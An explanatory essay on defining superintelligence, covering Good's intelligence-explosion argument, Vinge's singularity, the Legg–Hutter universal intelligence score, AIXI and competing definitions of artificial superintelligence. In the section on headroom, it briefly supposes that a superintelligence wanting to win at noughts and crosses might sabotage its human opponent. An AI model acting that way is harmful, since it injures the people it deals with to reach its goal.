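# Superintelligence: what lies above human-level intelligence and how it could be recognised

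## What superintelligence and the intelligence explosion mean

Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a process that might produce it, in which machines design better machines, those machines are better at designing the next ones, and machine intelligence grows rapidly. Either could happen without the other. Human engineers might build a superintelligence over decades of ordinary research, and an intelligence explosion might reach some limit before machines are far above the human level.

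Researchers often abbreviate artificial superintelligence as ASI and contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine with roughly the breadth and ability of a human. They disagree about how far above human ability a superintelligence must be, and about which humans it should be compared with.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He held that humanity's survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than any person could. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.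 The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument and fills in a step that Good skipped. If people build a machine more intelligent than any of them, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best they can design. Since people designed the first machine, this means it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The successor can do the same, as long as greater intelligence keeps bringing greater skill at design. Chalmers's first machine need only be somewhat more intelligent than the cleverest human, whereas Good's is already far more intelligent than anyone.

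This argument includes no estimate of how fast intelligence would increase or where the increase would stop. If each generation improves on the last by less and less, the total gain may be small. The argument also treats intelligence as something real, which one system can have more of than another. Chalmers assumes this openly and for convenience.

Good had sketched the same process three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could probably reach a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one. On these estimates, an ordinary baby and a future genius are close together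 in cost, and there is no obvious reason for machines to stop just past the genius.

I. J. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that one would arrive within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong, but this does little to weaken his argument for an intelligence explosion, which is about what happens once the first such machine exists.

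### Vinge's limit on prediction

Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made this uncertainty central to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which argued that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would be "a point where our models must be discarded". He called this point the Singularity, a word John von Neumann had used decades earlier, apparently about accelerating technology in general.

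Vinge reasoned by analogy. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would, he thought, leave the human past as far behind as humans have left other animals. He expected the event between 2005 and 2030, a window that is still open. He also suspected that speed was the lesser part of it. A human-like mind on a faster clock would be "weakly" superhuman; a "strongly" superhuman mind would think better, in ways that are hard to describe from below, much as a dog's mind running for a thousand years at high speed might never arrive at a human insight. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom later distinguished three forms of superintelligence, by speed, by collective organisation and by quality.)

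Fiction writers met the difficulty first. When Vinge tried to write a story close to the theme of the first human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that Vinge could not write it and neither could anyone else.

Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not predict its moves. Anyone who could would have played as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. But the programmers could still predict with some confidence that it would win most of its games. This is called Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer cannot foresee a smarter agent's actions but does expect it to succeed. That expectation depends on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve, which is easy for a chess computer.

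Vinge himself made a more modest claim in a 1998 email debate with Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and colleagues. He said superhuman intelligence would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which allows for some understanding. Finney challenged the popular comparison between humans facing superhuman minds and insects facing humans. He pointed out that insects predict us rather well in the respects that concern them. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and lice and cockroaches have always thrived around people. So humans might get a few simple things right about minds far beyond them. It is unclear how reassuring this is, since cockroaches can predict some human behaviour without understanding that people research pesticides.

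### Intelligence as success at reaching goals

Defining superintelligence requires some idea of what intelligence is. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence to find what they shared. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with an environment. Many mention success, profit or adjustment, which implies a goal. Many also stress learning and adaptation, which implies that the individual does not fully know the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter combined these features into a working definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that perceives and acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.

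Most of the debate about superintelligence relies on this sense of intelligence, which concerns results rather than mechanism, so a machine could count as highly intelligent while working nothing like a brain. It also leaves out consciousness. Chalmers takes machine consciousness seriously but sets it aside here, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any experience. Speed also matters, since Legg and Hutter see intelligence as adapting as quickly as the problem allows. A program that tries every possible answer will solve many problems eventually, but they do not regard that as much of a sign of intelligence.

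IQ is unsuitable for measuring superintelligence. An IQ score compares a person with a population whose average is set at 100 by convention, and it has no meaning apart from that population. Machines might differ from people, and from one another, by many orders of magnitude in intelligence.

The words "wide range" distinguish general ability from narrow ability. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at long division but can do nothing beyond arithmetic. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are far more impressive but still narrow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, excludes both because it requires a superintelligence to have superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks of human interest. Requiring breadth also guards against calling a system superintelligent because it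 has a shortcut for one task. Legg and Hutter recall that people once considered memory and mental arithmetic hallmarks of intelligence, until machines did them easily, and that machines then mastered chess largely through brute-force search.

### What "human level" leaves open

"Human level" covers a range of ability levels, so a claim that a machine has passed it means little until someone specifies which humans the machine is being compared with.

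A chess program can beat the median adult and lose to every serious club player, so whether a machine is above human level depends on which people it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, tested on ten broad faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. One must still choose how much of the sample a machine has to match. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the people on each. If a system is at the 99th percentile on all ten, about ten people in a sample of a thousand would still do better on any given faculty, and the thousand would probably include no great mathematician. Beating the best scorer is a stricter test, though the top score in a sample is an unreliable benchmark. Good's standard, "any man however clever",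 is stricter still.

Tools further complicate comparisons between people and machines. Burnell and colleagues want both to work under the same conditions, but they also want to test an AI system with whatever software its makers have built in. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. Human tools also keep improving. Genewein and colleagues argue that if people may use any technology they can invent, they could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and letting it do the work. To keep the comparison meaningful, they allow people only the technology of 2010.

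In the debate with Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argued that firms already make things too complex for one mind, such as the Boeing 747. A machine could therefore outperform every individual and still do less than an aircraft manufacturer can. For such reasons, "human level" is best read as the performance of a stated group of people, whether median adults, the best individual or organised experts, with stated time and tools.

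Current AI systems are above human level in some abilities and below it in others, however that level is defined. This mix is usually called jagged. Genewein and colleagues describe today's models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Their examples from 2026 include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids, and a run in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. OpenAI, which did the work, is the source for both. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) lists household tasks among those that people still do better than robots. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) found models strong in language and factual memory but weak in planning actions and in object permanence, the understanding that a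 thing still exists when it is out of sight, which human infants acquire. Those estimates compare a model's abilities with one another more than with people's, and the best models in the study were from Google's Gemini 3 generation, so newer ones may differ. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (March 2026) adds common sense and monitoring one's own thinking to the weaknesses, while describing coding as superhuman.

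### Headroom

Whether a machine can far exceed humans at a task depends on the task as well as the machine. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance with the same information and resources. Two simple cases show how it can be zero.

The first is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). If both sides play correctly the game is a draw, and an attentive adult can learn to play correctly in an afternoon, after which no intelligence, however great, can beat them on the board. However, Yudkowsky (2016) notes in *Superintelligent* that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win might sabotage its opponent. That would be a different and larger game, in which there is room to outperform a human.

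The second is guessing the tosses of a fair coin. Over a hundred tosses, every method of guessing gets fifty right on average, so a child, a physicist and any conceivable machine would do equally badly. A machine that filmed the coin leaving the thumb with a high-speed camera might do better, but it would have information the human guesser lacked, and headroom is defined with information held equal.

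Human performance is perfect in one case and no better than chance in the other, but neither leaves any room for improvement. So people being bad at something is not by itself evidence that a greater intelligence would be good at it. They may be bad at it because they reason poorly, or because the information needed to do better does not exist. Since no system can exceed humans at everything, a sensible definition of superintelligence has to allow for tasks where improvement is impossible. Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a system that, in each domain, is either better than all humans by a significant margin or already optimal.

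Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over how many important tasks resemble these two. People who expect little room for improvement on human performance suspect that many do, and that forecasting elections or running an economy is closer to the coin than experts like to admit. People who expect a great deal of room think the best human work in science and engineering falls well short of what the same evidence would support. Good, who was in the second group, conceded that machines might turn out merely "fantastically useful" for tasks needing only modest intelligence, but thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. An editor of the volume added a note to his essay warning that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The two remarks are compatible, since a machine can be far more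 capable than any scientist and still be slow on the hardest problems. Yudkowsky similarly argues that we can't infer how high a limit is from the fact that it exists. A supernova, for example, is not infinitely hot, but it is still far too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

This leaves three questions. What would count as superintelligence, given that "far above the human level" can mean many things? How could people recognise a superintelligent system if it is, by assumption, more capable than they are? And how much room is there above the best human performance, and in which tasks? Good's explosion depends heavily on the answer to the third question, because machines can keep designing better machines only while better designs are possible.

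## Two ways to define superintelligence: by what it can do and by what it can achieve

Suppose a system matches the top experts in every field but surpasses them in none. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* calls such a system "full" AGI and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond it. Genewein and colleagues think it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, though weaker than the kind their report is about. The two descriptions differ only in where they set the threshold for superintelligence.

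Most definitions of superintelligence are based on either ability or achievement. A system is superintelligent under an ability definition if it can do cognitive work that humans cannot, and under an achievement definition if it can bring about outcomes that a stated number of people cannot with stated time and tools. The two kinds of definition usually agree, because ability usually produces results. They differ when outcomes depend on something else, such as the number of minds at work, the tools they have or their access to the outside world.

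The best-known ability definitions are Bostrom's. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He left open how such an intellect would work and whether it would be conscious.

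The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test that serves as a simple example of an achievement definition, though he meant it for systems well short of superintelligence. As *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the machine gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. How the machine thinks doesn't matter, and anyone can check the bank balance. But a machine that staked all the money on a single fair bet at long odds would pass one time in ten, so an achievement definition has to require results that a system can produce reliably.

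### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's third chapter describes three forms superintelligence might take. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, compares being more intelligent to being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a brain copied into software. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To the emulation, a dropped teacup would seem to fall for hours.

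A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. It does best on work that its members can divide and do in parallel, and it can improve by gaining members or organising them better. Speed and numbers aren't interchangeable. As *Superintelligence 5* points out, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. This suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could. The obvious exception is that a group can combine the knowledge of different people, though a single fast mind might also try several approaches in turn.

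A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, but it need not be faster or better than people at the things they already do. Bostrom compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the gap between people who have a particular cognitive capability and people who lack it. People disagree about whether any mind could surpass ours in this way.

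Bostrom says that the three forms differ in direct reach because they suit different tasks. He argues that their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind could spend a million years of its own time on AI research, design a mind better than itself and hand over the problems it could not solve. This works only if the fast mind is able to find the better design, and Good's argument depends on the same assumption at every generation. Bostrom's argument also ignores how long this process would take.

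Counting indirect reach makes superintelligence hard to define, because humans have indirect reach too. If people can build a superintelligence, then everything it can do is within their indirect reach, so by that measure nothing they build could surpass them. A useful definition therefore has to compare only direct reach, or restrict what humans may build before they start the task.

### Five details every definition needs

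Applying either kind of definition requires knowing which humans the system must beat, how much time they have, which tools they may use, which tasks count and how large the margin must be. Many definitions specify only one or two of these.

Levels of AGI, a scheme by Morris and colleagues, rates a system by its performance and its generality. Level 1 is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Levels 2, 3 and 4 begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Level 5 system "outperforms 100% of humans". The scheme defines artificial superintelligence as a general system at Level 5. Narrow systems are rated on their own tasks. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are at Level 4, while AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish are at Level 5.

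The scheme is fairly clear about which humans it uses for comparison. Its percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so it compares a system's written English with that of literate, fluent adults. Level 5 also includes tasks that no human can do. Morris and colleagues suggest examples such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from huge volumes of data and communicating with animals.

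They are less specific about the other details and set no time limit. They say that which tools the human should have may depend on the task, since comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids is not very informative if the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. They expect that a general system would need to meet the standard on a very high percentage of tasks, though probably not all, but decline to give a figure. They also require no particular margin, so a system slightly better than the best person at most cognitive tasks would qualify as a superintelligence, although this is hard to reconcile with "far above".

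The 2023 levels classify systems only as narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria that still includes these levels, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to this and propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

Google DeepMind followed up the levels in March 2026 with the framework of ten faculties from Burnell and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original. They specify several of the missing details, including the human sample and the testing conditions, and they treat speed as partly cognitive and partly due to hardware. But the framework is meant to measure progress towards human-level intelligence, and it offers little help above that level because it scores a system by the percentage of people it outperforms. Two systems that outperform everyone would both score 100, even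 if one were far better than the other.

Some definitions do specify a margin. Chalmers equated superintelligence with a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The comparison conveys a very large gap, but it gives no way to measure one. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes to the other extreme with a formula. For each family of tasks, take the system's average lead over teams of human experts working under the same constraints, and divide it by the standard error of that lead:

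margin = average lead ÷ (standard deviation of the leads ÷ √number of tasks)

A system passes if the margin is at least 2 in every family, and it must also meet conditions on self-improvement and coordination.

This formula measures confidence that the system is ahead, but barely measures how far ahead it is. Someone who wanted to declare a system superintelligent could therefore reduce the lead required by adding tasks to the test. Suppose the leads have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 2 points, so the system needs an average lead of 4 points. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.1 points, and a lead of 0.2 points is enough.

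A more radical response is to stop listing tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that the range of possible skills is effectively unlimited, so testing them one by one could never end. It proposes a system that can adapt to exceed humans at anything they do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human domain, and it proposes measuring how long the system takes to adapt. This would stop a system from qualifying by memorising the test, but the definition would still have to specify which humans the system must exceed, and by how much.

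### Google DeepMind's bar

Genewein and colleagues give the most demanding and most fully specified achievement definition. They use AGI for a system at roughly the median human's level on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to Level 2 in the scheme of Morris and colleagues. For superintelligence, they compare the system with organised groups rather than the best individual. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and learning of 2010. It should also take less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more", and must do this across virtually all tasks of human interest.

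If the group has twenty thousand members, the system must improve on 200,000 years of expert work in one year. That is about the effort of a whole specialised research field or a very large corporation. The numbers are loose, and the report's summary mentions only thousands of experts. Genewein and colleagues want to convey a clear step above human-level AGI. They see no need for a sharp threshold because they treat intelligence as a continuum, measured in theory by the Legg–Hutter score (average performance over all computable tasks).

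The human side of the comparison is also idealised. In this definition, a collective's performance is the best that people recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through the best individual or a group of the ideal size. This raises the standard for tasks where adding people makes the result worse. Ten thousand novelists would probably write a worse novel than the best of them would alone, so the system has to beat the best novelist. A system could also outperform every real company and still fall short, because real companies coordinate less well than the idealised collective.

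The technology date deals with indirect reach. It stops the human standard from rising with every new tool, and it keeps the experts from building a superintelligence to do the work. Genewein and colleagues judge that the experts could not build one in ten years with the technology of 2010. There is some historical support for this, since AI researchers had not built a superintelligence by 2020, even though their tools improved every year.

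The fixed date can give the system an unfair advantage, however. A system built in 2026 has learned from sixteen years of science that the experts of 2010 never saw. If it designs a better battery than they could, some of the credit belongs to the chemists who published in those years. A fair comparison would have to withhold that knowledge from the system or use only problems where it makes no difference.

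Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, which needs no date. A system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of humans. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and set it aside for two reasons. It sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people using AI might keep contributing far into the superintelligent range. It could also be misunderstood to mean that people would no longer be needed at all. Even if they could add no cognitive work, people would still be needed to direct the system towards things that people find useful and worthwhile. The first reason seems stronger. A machine might be far more capable than any unaided human and still do slightly better with human help, and it would be odd to deny that it was superintelligent on that basis.

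| Definition | Which humans | Time | Tools | Tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2014 definition, in *AI as IA* | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Everyone who has the skill | Not stated | May depend on the task | Most cognitive tasks | Any lead |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Teams of experts | Same limits for both sides | Same for both sides | Every family in a set of tests | About two standard errors |
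| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Ten years, against about one for the system | Those of 2010 | Virtually all of human interest | Reliably better, and ten times faster |

### Hard cases

Both kinds of definition exclude a pocket calculator because its abilities are too narrow. Morris and colleagues place calculator software at Level 0, the level for things that are not AI, although on performance alone it would belong with Stockfish at Level 5. An achievement definition also excludes it for a second reason, which is that people in 2010 already had calculators.

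A million copies of an average researcher are harder to classify. An ability definition that applies to each mind separately would not count them as superintelligent, because no copy can do anything that the original could not. Bostrom would apply the definition to the group, which might then be a collective superintelligence. The copies might also meet Google DeepMind's definition. In one year they do a million years of work, five times as much as twenty thousand experts do in ten years. Whether they meet the definition depends on whether that much average work can replace 200,000 years of expert work.

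*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. In its simplest model, each worker has a coding skill and a writing skill, and a team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skill in each, which stays low if either average is low. A coder with skills of 9 and 1 has a competence of 1.8, as does a writer with skills of 1 and 9. Together they average 5 in both skills, so their competence is 5. Copies of a single worker gain nothing from being combined, because their average skills are the same as the original's. An AI with skills of 3 and 3 would have a competence of 3, which is higher than either person's alone, but a million copies of it would still be less competent per worker than the coder and the writer together.

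The copies would also have to coordinate. In the same model, output per worker is highest when a team has 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1 members, where c is the team's average coordination. The ordinary specialists have a c of 0.75, so their best team size is six. A best size of a million would require a c of about 0.999998. If c is above 1, a larger team always produces more per worker, and Imas and colleagues require a superintelligence to cross that threshold and to exceed every human at every skill. Their numbers are illustrative and don't show how real systems behave. But they also cite research from 2025 in which teams of language models failed 41 to 87 per cent of tasks through poor coordination, context lost in handovers and faulty checking, though newer models may do better.

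Digital researchers could get around both problems. Genewein and colleagues point out that one instance could become a specialist through many lifetimes of simulated experience and then be copied on demand. Instances could also directly share what they learn. With enough training and sharing, the copies would become a diverse team of experts, but they would then no longer be copies of an average researcher.

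Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* raise a different doubt about sheer numbers. One claims that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand or more between 1800 and 2000, and blames the way science spreads and rewards ideas. Another, who worked on graphene, replies that the easy discoveries were made first, and that each experiment after the simple early ones was harder. The thread includes no data that could settle the matter. On either account, a million more researchers would produce far less than a million times as much.

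A human-level mind running a million times faster than a person would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds. Whether it counts as superintelligent under an ability definition depends on how the definition treats time. The mind is far above human level if the time limit is one human lifetime, but only human-level if there is no limit, because an ordinary person who lived long enough could have all the same thoughts. Burnell and colleagues avoid this choice by measuring speed separately.

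By an achievement definition, the fast mind also gets a million years of thought into a year, and it has an advantage over the million copies because it has nobody to coordinate with. Vinge's point about the fast dog still applies, since an average human mind at high speed might never have an expert's insight. The fast mind would also have to wait for the outside world, and an experiment that takes a day would seem to it to last more than 2,700 years. In medical research, if a question can only be settled by following patients for five years, Google DeepMind's human experts have time to answer it and a machine with one year does not, however intelligent it is. The requirement to be ten times faster therefore needs an exception for tasks that nothing could speed up, much like the one Yudkowsky makes for tasks where performance is already optimal.

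The two families of definitions give different answers for a system that understands something no human can but is unable to act on it. Suppose a system has found a pattern in the climate record that lets it foresee droughts years ahead, but it has no screen, speaker or network connection. By an ability definition it is superintelligent, at least in climate science, because it has done cognitive work beyond any human, but it doesn't meet an achievement definition because it changes nothing. If someone attaches a printer, farmers can use its forecasts without understanding them, so the achievement verdict changes even though the system's mind is the same. Without the printer, the system is also hard to classify under schemes like Levels of AGI, which are about ability but measure it through performance, because it has no output to measure.

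The last case is humanity today as someone in 1900 would judge it. Twenty thousand of that year's best experts, with ten years and the tools of their time, could not have sequenced a genome or landed anyone on the Moon. By an achievement definition dated 1900, humanity today is superintelligent in science and engineering, though perhaps not in philosophy or music. It does not meet an ability definition that applies to individuals, because a baby from 1900 who grew up today would presumably learn to program as easily as anyone else. Most of the change since then has been in knowledge, tools, numbers and organisation. Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence is defined by comparison with any current cognitive system, so humanity today may well qualify if "current" means 1900.

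This case also suggests that Google DeepMind's definition will be useful only for a limited time. People in 2060, with the tools of 2060, may outperform the experts of 2010 at nearly everything. An AI system that did the same in 2060 might be no better than the people around it. A fixed date keeps the threshold constant, but as the date recedes, the threshold indicates less about whether a machine surpasses the humans of its own time.

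### The case for each family

The main argument for ability definitions is that they describe the mind itself, not the resources available to it. The drought forecaster did not become more intelligent when it got a printer, and present-day people did not become more intelligent by inheriting antibiotics. Morris and colleagues make a practical version of this argument when they say a definition should depend on a system's potential, not its deployment. Laws, safety worries or public distrust might keep a system from ever doing a job it is able to do, without making it any less capable. An ability definition can also give warning, since a government would want to know that a system can design a dangerous virus before the system does so.

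But nobody can observe an ability directly, so an examiner has to infer it from performance, which becomes difficult when the examiner is less capable than the system. Ability definitions also depend on what counts as one mind, which decided the cases of the million copies and of humanity since 1900.

Achievement definitions avoid that question. If the result is the same, a rival company or a hostile army has little reason to care whether it faces one brilliant mind, one fast mind or a million ordinary ones. Results are also easier to observe, at least in some fields. People can check that a proof is valid or that a drug works, even if they could not have found either themselves.

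But money, equipment, luck and inherited knowledge can also produce results that other people could not match, so a definition based on achievement has to control for each of them. Every added control makes it harder to observe whether a system meets the definition. Nobody will ever give twenty thousand experts ten years and the technology of 2010 to see what they produce. The nearest substitute is a problem that a whole field has already worked on for a decade without solving, and such problems are a small and unrepresentative part of "virtually all tasks".

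Once a definition specifies fair resources, repeated trials and a way for the system to communicate, the two kinds of definition give the same answer in most cases. The remaining differences matter for the intelligence explosion. A machine that can design a better machine has the ability that Good's argument requires. But building its successor is an achievement, because someone must make the chips, supply the power and run the training.

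## Whether intelligence has a single scale that continues past humans

Describing a system as above human level places it on a scale. This is often easy for a single task. Chess players, for example, can be ranked by their results against each other. But superintelligence concerns nearly all tasks, so an overall ranking has to combine thousands of comparisons into one. If there is no principled way to do that, a machine could be better than people at many things and worse at others without being above or below them overall.

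### The Legg–Hutter score

The most ambitious attempt at a single scale is the Legg–Hutter score. It turns the idea of intelligence as success in a wide range of environments into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (upsilon) is the score. π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. An environment could in principle be anything from a coin-guessing game to a career in chemistry. E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1.

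K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, but almost certainly no short program can print a trillion random digits. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which is 2^(−K(μ)).

Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They note that intelligence tests already rely on it. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

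A toy case with three environments and two agents shows how the formula works. The complexities are far smaller than real ones would be.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing the same button | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Play a board game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

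The learner scores (1/2 × 0.8) + (1/4 × 0.6) + (1/8 × 0.2) = 0.575. The specialist scores 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.125 = 0.35. If the three environments counted equally, the two agents would tie, so the learner's lead comes entirely from the weights.

Deep Blue scores low on this scale for the same reason. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, because Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns outside chess. Perfect play at a complex task adds very little to the score by itself. A task whose shortest description takes 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, has a weight of roughly 10⁻³⁰.

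*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this weighting and its appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for reasoning with the razor. But the razor is a principle about which explanations to believe, and it doesn't obviously determine how much success in each environment should count.

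### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that achieves the formula's maximum score is called AIXI. Hutter devised AIXI several years before the score, which derives from that work. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, and its initial credence in each environment μ is the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it raises its credence in the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers it in the others. It then considers every future that might follow from each possible action and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

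AIXI has the highest possible average score over all environments, but it does not do best in every one. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Answering "Yes" wins the note, and by the thirteenth note any intelligent player says "Yes" every time. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. The intelligent player still scores higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, because it favours choices that are likely to succeed given what the agent knows.

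Nobody can build AIXI or calculate its score. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. A search can keep finding shorter descriptions, but it isn't always possible to tell when it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore call the score "only asymptotically computable" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Even if Kolmogorov complexity were computable, calculating AIXI's expected rewards over all possible futures would be infeasible.

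Researchers can approximate both. A test could sample environments at random and use a measure of complexity that is computable because it also counts running time. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has used such a measure to build a working test from sequence puzzles. Genewein and colleagues report that brute-force approximations to AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment, so a fair comparison would first give it the model's training data. Even then, a specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, though AIXI would eventually win as the set became broader.

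This scale certainly extends above humans, since AIXI has the highest possible score and people fall short of it. Nobody has measured a human score, so the size of the gap is unknown. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments but are unsure about complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. They wonder whether people would score all that highly compared with some learning algorithms. A computable agent can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes, but the proof relies on an agent with AIXI's opening moves stored in a table, and there is no general method for compiling that table.

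### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. The formula does not specify which machine to use.

Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a fixed interpreter program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of the interpreter. This difference hardly matters for many purposes, but the Legg–Hutter score weights each environment by 2 to the power of minus its complexity. If two machines can each imitate the other with a 20-bit interpreter, the weights they give the same environment can differ by a factor of about a million.

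In the toy case, suppose that another reference machine has the board game built in. On that machine, describing the game takes 1 bit and describing the same-button environment takes 3. The specialist's score rises to 0.61 and the learner's falls to 0.35, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be arbitrarily bad. Their main construction takes any rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing, and a reference machine that gives a very short description to one particular environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule. Once the agent deviates, the environment becomes what they call hell, where the reward is zero forever.

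An AIXI built on this machine starts with a strong belief that disobeying the rule leads to hell. Only disobeying could test that belief, and this seems too dangerous to AIXI, while nothing it sees when obeying counts against the belief. So it follows the rule as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the rule gets only every third bit right, AIXI will do worse than someone tossing a coin, who would get about half right.

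An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score almost the minimum when measured with another. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

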